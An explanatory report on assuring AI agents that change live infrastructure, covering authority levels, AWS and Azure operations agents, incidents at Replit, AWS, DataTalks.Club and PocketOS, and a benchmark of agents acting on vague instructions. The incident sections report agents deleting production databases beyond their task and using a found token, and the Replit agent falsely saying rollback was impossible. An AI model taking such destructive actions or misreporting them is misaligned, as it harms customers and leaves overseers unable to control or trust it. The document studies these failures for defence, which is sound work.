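# Safety and reliability assurance for AI systems that change live infrastructure

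## What does AI-driven infrastructure automation do, and what has to be assured?

AI-driven infrastructure automation uses artificial intelligence to operate the computers, networks and databases behind online services. Its newest form is the operations agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their results. The agent looks for the cause of a fault and, if the operator allows it, repairs the fault by restarting a program, changing a setting or moving traffic to other machines. This work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), which keeps services available and repairs them when they fail. Amazon and Microsoft sell agents for SRE, and their customers have to decide how much access to give them.

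### How an online service runs

An online shop consists of many programs, called services. One shows the catalogue, another holds the basket, and another takes the order at checkout. Each service usually runs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs so that it behaves the same way on any machine. Many companies manage their containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014. An engineer specifies how many copies of the checkout service should exist, and Kubernetes compares that number with the number running and starts or stops copies until they match.

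Kubernetes can replace a checkout container with an identical one within seconds because the container holds nothing that needs to be kept. The customers' orders are stored in a database, and deleting it loses them unless someone has kept a backup.

Engineers monitor all this through telemetry: logs of individual events, metrics such as the share of failed requests, traces that follow one request from service to service, and alerts that fire when a metric crosses a limit. They change the system largely through infrastructure as code, which consists of text files that declare which servers, networks and databases should exist. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with the existing resources and creates, changes or deletes resources until they match. Engineers can return to earlier versions of the files. *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business,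 AWS, describes the alternative, in which a team edits its infrastructure by hand, gets an unwanted result, and can neither track nor revert the edits. But with infrastructure as code, if someone removes the lines that declare a database and runs the tool, the tool may delete the database.

Kubernetes is part of the shop's control plane, the shared software that handles tasks such as routing, deployment and scaling for other components. A crash in one checkout container affects only the customers whose requests reach it, while a wrong routing rule can cut off every service at once. Engineers call the extent of such harm the blast radius. To protect customers, they test changes in staging, a copy of the system without real users, before deploying them to production, the live system. Staging rarely has the same traffic or data as production, so a change can work in staging and still fail in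 production.

### A slow checkout

Suppose the shop's checkout slows down one evening. Opening a database connection takes time, so the checkout service keeps a set of connections open, called a connection pool, and reuses them. A deployment that afternoon cut the pool from 50 connections to 5 by mistake. If each order occupies a connection for a tenth of a second, 50 connections can serve 500 orders a second, and 5 can serve 50. In the afternoon customers place 30 orders a second, and nobody notices a problem. In the evening they place 60 a second, ten more than the service can handle. After five minutes 3,000 orders are waiting, and a new customer waits a minute.

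An agent with access to the shop's systems could try several repairs. It could restart the checkout service, which empties the queue. A check ten seconds later would pass, because the wait is only two seconds, but the pool still has 5 connections and the queue is growing again. The agent could instead restore the setting to 50, which removes the cause. Or it could recreate the database, which means deleting the old one and building a new one. This would not fix the fault, which is in the checkout service's settings, and it would destroy every order placed since the last backup. An agent might still try it, because the logs are full of database calls that timed out and replacing a misbehaving component is normal practice with containers.

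Operators distinguish diagnosis, which finds the cause of a failure, from mitigation, which changes the system to restore service. They often mitigate first. A restart that keeps the service running for ten minutes while someone looks for the cause can be a good decision, provided that nobody assumes it has fixed the underlying problem.

### From scripts to language-model agents

Operators have long written scripts for repairs that recur. A script might restart the checkout whenever response times pass some limit, and on the evening in question it would do so again and again until the customers went to bed. Fixed rules of a more refined kind adjust capacity. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler in Kubernetes computes the number of copies of a service as

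$$n_{\text{new}} = \left\lceil n_{\text{now}} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

so that four copies running at 90% of their processor allowance, against a target of 60%, become six. The rule works well for the problem it fits. A checkout that is waiting for database connections uses little processor time, so an autoscaler that watches the processor would see no reason to act.

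Researchers have wanted to go further since at least 2003, when Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM set out a programme they called autonomic computing, in which systems would configure, repair and protect themselves. In their 2026 survey of AI in network and IT operations, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues treat today's agents as a return to that goal with new tools.

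Learned controllers, which came after rules and before agents, replace hand-set thresholds with predictions from data. Google's Autopilot sets the memory and processor limits of computing jobs based on their past use. The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings to the operators; by 2018, its successor was applying them directly. Every five minutes, this controller read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the actions predicted to save the most energy within a set of safety limits. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The local control system checked every instruction again before carrying it out, and the operators could return to conventional control at any time.

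These limits were comparatively easy to write down because the controller only adjusted known physical settings within known ranges. A language-model agent has no such short list of possible actions. Bilal and colleagues describe what an agent should do when a service slows after a routine deployment, a case very like the shop's. The agent should look up recent changes and the service's owner, run a few queries that can distinguish between rival explanations, and propose a mitigation such as undoing the change or shifting traffic. Any action that would alter the system then has to pass checks and is applied first to a small part of the system.

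Microsoft presents this flexibility as the advantage over scripts, since the agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and more capacity in another, depending on what its investigation found. But this also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run almost any command that an engineer could type into the command-line tool for Azure, the company's cloud. Bilal and colleagues list new ways to fail, including wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence and manipulation through text the agent reads. They also warn against assuming that every operations problem needs a language model, since older methods based on maps of service dependencies can locate many faults at less cost and with reasoning that people can follow.

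### Four levels of authority

How much these failures matter depends on what the agent may do. The table gives four authority levels, each applied to the slow checkout.

| Authority level | What the agent may do | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Query telemetry, settings and records of recent changes | Reports that the pool shrank from 50 connections to 5 |
| Propose changes | Also write out a specific change, for a person or another system to apply | Drafts the edit that restores the setting |
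| Execute a limited set of changes | Also apply certain kinds of change to certain targets, subject to any approval the operator requires | Restores the setting itself, but cannot touch the database |
| Act continuously without approval | Watch the system and apply changes as it finds reasons to, with no person deciding on each | Adjusts the checkout's settings day and night |

Bilal and colleagues use a similar ladder and define each of its rungs, numbered *k*, by three things:

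$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

Here the two *T*s are the tools with which the agent can read and change the system, and *G* is the set of gates, which are checks outside the model that a change must pass before it runs, such as a person's approval or a test that the database has a current backup. Under this definition, authority is a property of the whole arrangement, so two operators can run the same model with the same tools at different levels if only one requires approval. The definition also explains why the line between proposing and executing has to lie in the permissions. An agent instructed only to propose changes still has the authority to delete a database if its credentials allow it.

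### What two current products may change

Amazon (2025) presented AWS DevOps Agent in December 2025 as a customer's "on-call operational team". By December 2026 Amazon had renamed it AWS Ops Agent. The agent could only investigate and make recommendations until 25 August 2026, when, according to AWS's *What's new* page, it gained the ability to change customers' resources. By default, read-only actions are on and actions that create or modify resources are off.

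Once a customer has switched them on, the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it will affect and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". The programming interface works the same way. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction* reference, the agent pauses until it receives a decision of "approved" or "rejected". Since 2 December 2026, AWS's *Document history* has also listed instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it midway and rolling it back.

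Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources, change the boundaries on permissions, or hand a role with its own permissions to another service, according to AWS's guide as quoted in Takayama (2026), *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. Takayama also tried the feature on two faults from a demonstration kit. In the first, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent worked out a repair, but the product blocked it because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. These tests show that the approval step and the list work as AWS describes, but two faults are too few to show how often the agent's repairs are right.

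Azure SRE Agent became generally available in March 2026 (dchelupati, 2026, *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*). Customers can choose between two modes. In Review mode, the agent asks before it changes anything in Azure, but it can send emails and chat messages and query outside data sources without asking. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. In both modes, Microsoft blocks delete and remove commands, as well as every command for its store of passwords and keys. A new agent has read-only access until the customer grants it more.

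According to Microsoft's *Run modes* guide as of June 2026, an agent starts in Review mode by default, but an incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting takes precedence. A customer who has granted permission to make changes and then sets up an incident plan without changing the mode therefore gets an agent that changes the live system without asking, even though the guide recommends Review mode for production incidents. This is limited execution if the agent's permissions cover one service, but close to the highest authority level if they cover everything the shop runs.

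AWS's agent makes no change to a customer's AWS resources without approval, while Microsoft's may make many without it, depending on two settings. Neither would delete the shop's database, but an agent that is barred from deleting things can still do a lot of harm. For example, a command that sets the number of checkout copies to zero would close the shop without deleting anything.

Customers can also move the point of approval by connecting products. AWS has published a design in which its agent sends a repair plan to Kiro, AWS's coding agent, which edits the code and submits the edit for review. Deployment follows automatically once a person accepts the edit, which is the only human step between the alarm and the repaired system. The reviewer has to work out from the changed files what the edit will do to the running system.

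### Why acting differs from advising

The main argument for letting agents act is that it saves time. Microsoft gives the times as five minutes to investigate a problem and another ten to click through the repair. In the shop, every minute of delay adds 600 orders to the queue, so an agent that waits for an engineer to wake up also causes harm, though of a familiar kind.

Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, and an engineer who reads "recreate the database" will probably stop and ask why. When an AI system runs that command itself, the change takes effect in seconds and for every user. If the aim was to repair an online shop's checkout, the command can also break the catalogue and the basket, which may use the same database and were working before the repair.

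Some changes also have effects that cannot be undone. Restoring the pool setting is easy to reverse, but orders that existed only in a deleted database cannot be recovered. Many actions are only partly reversible. A restart, for example, interrupts orders in progress, and some of those customers may already have paid. Rollback, which returns a system to its recorded state from before a change, does not refund a card payment or recall an email. Destructive changes to live systems have already happened, in incidents at the software company PocketOS and at AWS, where engineers were using Kiro.

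An action also alters the evidence about what went wrong. In Microsoft's example of its agent at work, an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. because a service's memory use has reached 94%. The agent's records include a restart that solved the same problem in January. Someone approves another restart, and memory use falls to 42%. Microsoft presents this as a success, and it does solve the immediate problem for the person on call. But the problem had come back, so the January restart had probably relieved a symptom without fixing the cause. The second restart wiped the memory that an engineer might have examined to find the leak, and the agent's records now contain two successful restarts.

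### Reliability, robustness, safety and assurance

An agent can be good in one respect and bad in another, and four words keep the respects apart.

Reliability means that the agent works repeatedly. One successful repair of the connection pool is weak evidence that the next one will succeed. If an agent repairs a fault correctly nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it repairs ten faults in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

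Robustness means that the agent keeps working under noise, change and attack. For example, metrics may arrive late, a team may have renamed the checkout service since the agent last checked, or a customer may have typed an instruction to the agent into the delivery-address field, which is then copied to the logs. An agent can be perfectly reliable in a clean test environment and still fail in all these conditions.

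Safety means the agent does no unacceptable harm, whether or not the repair succeeds. Suppose an agent restores the pool setting in 99 incidents and recreates the database in the hundredth. Its success rate is 99%, but no shop could keep using the agent. An agent that gives up on half the incidents and calls an engineer is far less useful but may be much safer. The operator has to decide beforehand what harm is unacceptable. Microsoft's sample request for a restart includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Most shops would accept that to end a long slowdown, but few would accept losing even one paid order.

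Assurance is justified confidence in all three. An agent can be safe without being assured, if its operator has no good reason to think it is safe. The justification holds only for a particular arrangement of model, tools, permissions and gates. Evidence that an agent diagnoses slow checkouts well supports giving it read access, but does not show that it will choose the right repair or that the gates will stop a wrong one.

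Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records, from a search that ran to August 2026, and found that assurance does not keep pace with the authority operators give to AI agents. The evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for those that change configurations or run without supervision, where the stakes are highest. They propose an "assurance contract" that ties each level of authority to the evidence and gates it requires. They also warn against relying on evidence gathered elsewhere. For example, a network checker with a long record of catching bad configurations is a good candidate for a gate, but that record does not show that an agent has ever worked safely behind it.

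## What has gone wrong when AI agents changed live systems?

Since mid-2025, AI agents have deleted live databases and other running infrastructure at several companies. Public records are detailed enough to reconstruct four incidents: on the app-building platform Replit in July 2025, at AWS in December 2025, at the course provider DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. All four involved coding agents, which engineers use to write and run software, rather than the operations agents that Amazon and Microsoft sell. Coding agents act with whatever access their users give them, which in a small company often includes access to the live system.

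### Replit, July 2025

On Replit, people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin spent nine days making an app this way for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for software companies. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so this one consisted only of written instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries returned no results, and the agent then ran commands that deleted the live data. It could do this because the development and live versions of the app shared a single database, which SaaStr's team had not realised.

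The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported, and Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr called the agent's claim deception, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That alone could explain a confident wrong answer. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

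Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can view the live data of most apps only through a read-only copy, which protects the data even if the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would protect a code freeze as well, since the user has to keep the agent in that mode.

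### AWS Cost Explorer and Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows AWS customers what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China. The Financial Times and Amazon agree on this, and Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, but they disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to that summary, engineers had allowed Kiro, AWS's coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions as those engineers. AWS would normally require a second person's approval,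 but it did not in this case.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another AWS coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer was using a role, or set of permissions, that allowed more than it should have, and Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also stressed that the event affected only one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the disruption was brief, but didn't say how long it lasted. It had been reported as 13 hours.

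Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later issued a stronger denial on its own site, calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something broke inside Amazon without affecting AWS or its customers. Amazon's statement to The Decoder mentions safeguards introduced "following these events", in the plural.

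Amazon did not deny in any of these replies that Kiro deleted the environment. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. So someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the authorisation requests, and it is unclear from either account which happened. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder thought this fitted poorly with the claim of mere user error. That criticism has some merit, because if one engineer's mistake can take down a service, the process that allowed it is also at fault.

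A similar dispute followed outages of Amazon's shopping site and app in March 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal document, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. Someone removed the reference before a staff meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The incidents may have come from ordinary deployments of code that an AI tool had helped write, so they are weaker evidence about agents that act on live systems.

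### Could any tool have caused it?

AWS had a far larger outage two months before the Kiro incident, with no AI agent involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DNS translates a name into the numeric addresses of the machines it refers to.

One program, the Planner, regularly wrote plans listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that the work would continue if one copy failed. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest and started deleting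 old ones. By the time the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted that plan because it was very old, even though it was now live.

DynamoDB's main address then pointed to no machines, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers restored it by hand after about two and a half hours. Services that depended on DynamoDB had problems until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault.

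Amazon is therefore right that automation without AI can delete something live, and can do much more damage than Kiro did. It is also right that the same role in other hands could have deleted the Cost Explorer environment. But its claim leaves out how likely each tool is to try. A simple model separates the two questions. If $N$ is the number of changes made in a year, $p$ the share of them that would do serious harm if they ran, and $q$ the share of those harmful changes that get past permissions and gates, then the expected number of incidents is

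$$H = N \times p \times q$$

Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 changes a year, one in a thousand would be seriously harmful ($p$), and the gates miss one harmful change in ten ($q$). The company should expect one incident a year. Amazon's explanation concerns $q$, since it was that the role was too broad and no second person had to review the change. The Financial Times's account also concerns $p$, since in it the idea of deleting the environment came from the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts. Even if agents' changes were exactly as likely to be harmful as engineers' changes, a company whose agents made twenty times as many would expect twenty incidents a year unless it improved its gates.

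The two outages also differ in what engineers could do afterwards. The DynamoDB automation followed fixed rules, so AWS could identify the steps that led to the failure and change the code. Kiro made its plan during the task, so there was no faulty line of code to remove. The remedies Amazon has announced, such as peer review and staff training, do not change the model.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

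Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning, and teaches Terraform in some of them. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of another project to AWS. He described what followed in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

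Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the existing resources it manages. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything as if nothing existed yet. The command *terraform destroy* deletes whatever the state file lists. Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. Grigorev had also just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one.

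At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev's agent ran Terraform and started creating around a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so the agent was applying the plan while he was still reading it. He stopped it, worked out that the state file was missing, and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone. While the agent worked, he copied over an archive containing the old state file and told the agent where to find it.

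The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice. The new file had listed only duplicates, so *terraform destroy* would have been a reasonable way to clean them up, but the old file listed the live course platform. The agent proposed the command, saying it was simpler than deleting resources one by one. Grigorev agreed and let it run, and the platform went down at about 11 p.m. His reason for thinking the command was safe was out of date by then, much like the Enactor's check.

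The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' work. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added 10% to his bill, and AWS found a backup copy that he could not see from his own account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

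Grigorev says he relied on the agent too much, but he does not blame it. He says the real problem was a process that let it reach production at all. He also told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run *destroy*, because he knows exactly what that does. So the agent did contribute, by splitting the work with Grigorev in a way that left neither keeping track of which state file was in use.

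### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

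To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets programs send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed programs to delete production volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the production database in nine seconds, according to Crane.

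The next morning, rental offices had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms what Crane wrote about the request and the token. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project, but admitted that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Still, the ordinary tokens he lists are restricted only by account, workspace or project, not by kind of operation, such as managing web addresses.

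Crane also believed the backups had been deleted, because according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, but it covered only volumes deleted through its website. Customers had 48 hours to reverse those deletions, while a delete command sent directly by a program had no such delay. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion should have been impossible and that the company had tests ("evals") for this. Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of Railway's own agent, which stages destructive changes for a person to review. Crane's agent was a different one and sent its command directly. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay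 to commands sent by programs.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. This matches Crane's account, written on a Saturday, which said the deletion had happened the previous afternoon and gave 23 April as the day before the deletion. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had "all their data".

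Some summaries still give an earlier version of events. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose text is labeled AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had gone without a clear answer from Railway about recovery. By then, his customers were working again from the old backup.

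### Later cases and the outages of November 2026

Similar reports have continued, mostly with less detail. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data, a worse outcome than in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases. In September, a developer lost some 48,000 files in under two minutes, allegedly to Claude Code, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The loss affected one person's work and did not interrupt a service.

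In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent was working unsupervised and had access to the server that held the finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

The large outages of November 2026 are a different kind of case. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) lists several within a week. Microsoft's email service Exchange Online was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. A router fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. United Airlines and an internal National Security Agency network also had failures. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National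 Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said that authorities attributed the disruptions to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before.

In this explanation, AI plays its part before anyone changes a system. Models have found thousands of security flaws in a few months, so administrators have to install more patches with less time to test each one. In the model above, $N$ has risen, and haste may have raised $p$ and $q$ as well. None of these organisations has blamed a change made by an AI agent. The link to patching is also weak in individual cases. Microsoft attributed its outage to two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, and a router fault may have nothing to do with a patch.

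### What the four incidents have in common

In each of the four main incidents, the agent had access that its task did not require, and it could carry out the deletion without approval from anyone who understood what would be removed. In at least three of them, written instructions failed to prevent the deletion.

| Condition | Replit | Kiro | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access beyond the task | Development and live app shared one database | Agent had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad | One Terraform setup covered the new website and the live platform | Token for web addresses could also delete storage |
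| No effective review of the deletion | Agent acted during a freeze | No second person had to approve | Grigorev saw the command but did not know what it would now delete | A single request was enough |
| Prohibition existed only as text | Eleven warnings in capitals | None reported | Instruction to leave production alone | Rules in Cursor and in the project |
| Backups lost or apparently lost | Agent wrongly said that rollback was impossible | Not reported | Deleted with the database, but AWS had kept a copy | Missing from the customer's view |

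These conditions are good candidates for fixing, but the table cannot show how much each one matters. Many companies probably give agents too much access without having an incident, and they do not write about it. To measure the effect of broad permissions, someone would have to compare companies that grant them with similar companies that do not.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, which sells a product for controlling agents, collects 188 cases, none involving an attacker. The cases show what such failures look like, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has published how many changes agents made in the same period. The 188 failures would be about one in 530 changes if agents made 100,000, but about two in a million if they made 100 million.

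Published cases are also unrepresentative. A deleted database attracts attention, while an agent that moves traffic to the wrong servers for ten minutes may leave no trace outside the company. Near misses are even harder to find. Grigorev stopped the agent's first mistake that evening, when it was building a hundred unwanted resources, and the public knows about it only because a disaster followed an hour later. Large companies have lawyers and customers to consider, so they are less free to publish their failures than the founders of small firms. The Kiro incident became public through unnamed sources.

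An agent's explanation of its actions deserves particular caution. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a confession. The agent said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. But read literally, the rule it quoted applies only to commands in git, a tool for keeping versions of code, and not to deleting a storage volume.

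A language model generates such a reply as it does any other text, from the conversation so far, which by then includes an angry question and a list of rules. The reply may well be right, and the guess about staging fits the sequence of events. But the Replit agent's statements about its own deletion included the false claim that recovery was impossible, and nothing in the wording distinguished that claim from the true ones. Logs of commands, permissions and state files are better evidence of what happened, though they don't show why the agent chose one action over another. To learn that, researchers have to run the same task many times and change one thing at a time, as they have done in experiments with vaguely worded instructions.

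## Why do agents act on the wrong target or go too far?

An instruction to change a system must specify the action, its target, and whether that target belongs to the live system or a test copy. People often leave out at least one of these. A colleague who knows the system can fill the gap from memory or ask, but an agent has only the names, dates and settings it finds while it works, and it often acts on the interpretation they make most plausible.

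### One instruction in the shop

Suppose an engineer at the online shop types "clean up the old database". The shop has three databases, with a copy of each in staging. *orders-2023* holds the live orders. *orders-2025*, the one the engineer means, is left over from an abandoned migration. *reports* is used only on the first of each month, to produce the accounts. "Clean up" could mean deleting a database, archiving it first, or removing old rows from it. Three actions, three databases and two environments give 18 possible readings of the request, and the engineer intends only one of them.

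If an agent sorts the databases by age and deletes the oldest, *orders-2023*, the shop will stop working. An agent that checks for recent connections instead will find none to *orders-2025*, but also none to *reports* in the past three weeks. If it deletes both, it will complete the task but also destroy the accounts, and nobody will notice until the first of the month. Even an agent that picks the right database can go too far, for example by deleting the whole group of cloud resources around it, including a network rule that the live database also uses.

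The engineer could have prevented most of this by writing "In production, save a final copy of *orders-2025*, then delete it and change nothing else". But a precise instruction doesn't prevent every mistake. At DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev told his agent to delete only the duplicates, and it destroyed the live platform because the state file had changed in the meantime.

### How UnderSpecBench works

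*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the wording of an instruction matters. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting stale code branches, rolling back a release in staging and silencing a known alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. For each, the researchers wrote one complete instruction by hand and derived 31 variants by swapping phrases, giving 2,208 prompts in total.

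The variants differ along three axes:

- **Intent clarity** has four levels. The first states the action in full, and later ones strip out context and add hints of a production setting.
- **Target certainty** also has four levels, from a unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The prompt places the same operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread.

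These correspond to the action, object and environment that an access control model from NIST, the US standards agency, requires for any decision to authorise a request. The system, tools and right answer are the same in all 32 versions of a task, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

Each agent worked in an isolated container with confirmation prompts switched off. It used real tools where they were light enough to run there, and imitations of heavier ones such as the Kubernetes command line. An oracle, the procedure that decides whether a result was correct and safe, compared the system's state before and after the run and did not rely on the agent's own report. It checked the differences against a list of objects the agent should have changed and a list it should have left alone. A run was a safe success only if the agent made the intended change and no other. A run was an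 overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than necessary.

The researchers tested five combinations of model and coding tool. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source tool. They also ran Haiku in Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex.

### What vague wording did

The table shows how behaviour changed from the clearest to the vaguest wording, or from low to high blast radius. The last three columns cover only runs where the agent acted. A run can count as both wrong-target and over-broad.

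| Axis | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-broad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent clarity | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target certainty | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets did by far the most harm. The drop to 8.6% is a poor measure of the agents' skill, though. When several objects fit the words, even a skilled agent can't tell which one the user meant, and it will usually be wrong if it acts. The mistake is to act at all, which the agents still did in 59.5% of those runs. Vague intent mattered less, because an agent that knows the object can often work out what to do with it.

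The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone who runs a live system. A sensible agent would ask more readily when a mistake would cost more. If $p$ is the chance that its reading is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong action and $c$ the cost of asking, it should ask whenever

$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

Suppose an agent can ask a question and get an answer in five minutes. If a wrong guess would destroy a test database that takes ten minutes to rebuild, the agent may guess when it is more than 50% sure. If recovering the live orders would take 40 hours, it should ask unless it is about 99.8% sure. The agents in UnderSpecBench barely adjusted to the stakes. However, only the description of the stakes changed, so an agent that inspected the container would have found the same system at both levels. This may have made the warnings less convincing.

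The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, including those in which the agent asked or stopped, the overstep rate was 27.0 to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode and Haiku in Claude Code each overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of its runs and Haiku in 48.4%, so DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs and Haiku in 27.0%. DeepSeek-v4 also had more safe successes, 36.8% against 21.4%, and an operator who counted only completed tasks would have chosen it even though it overstepped most often over all runs.

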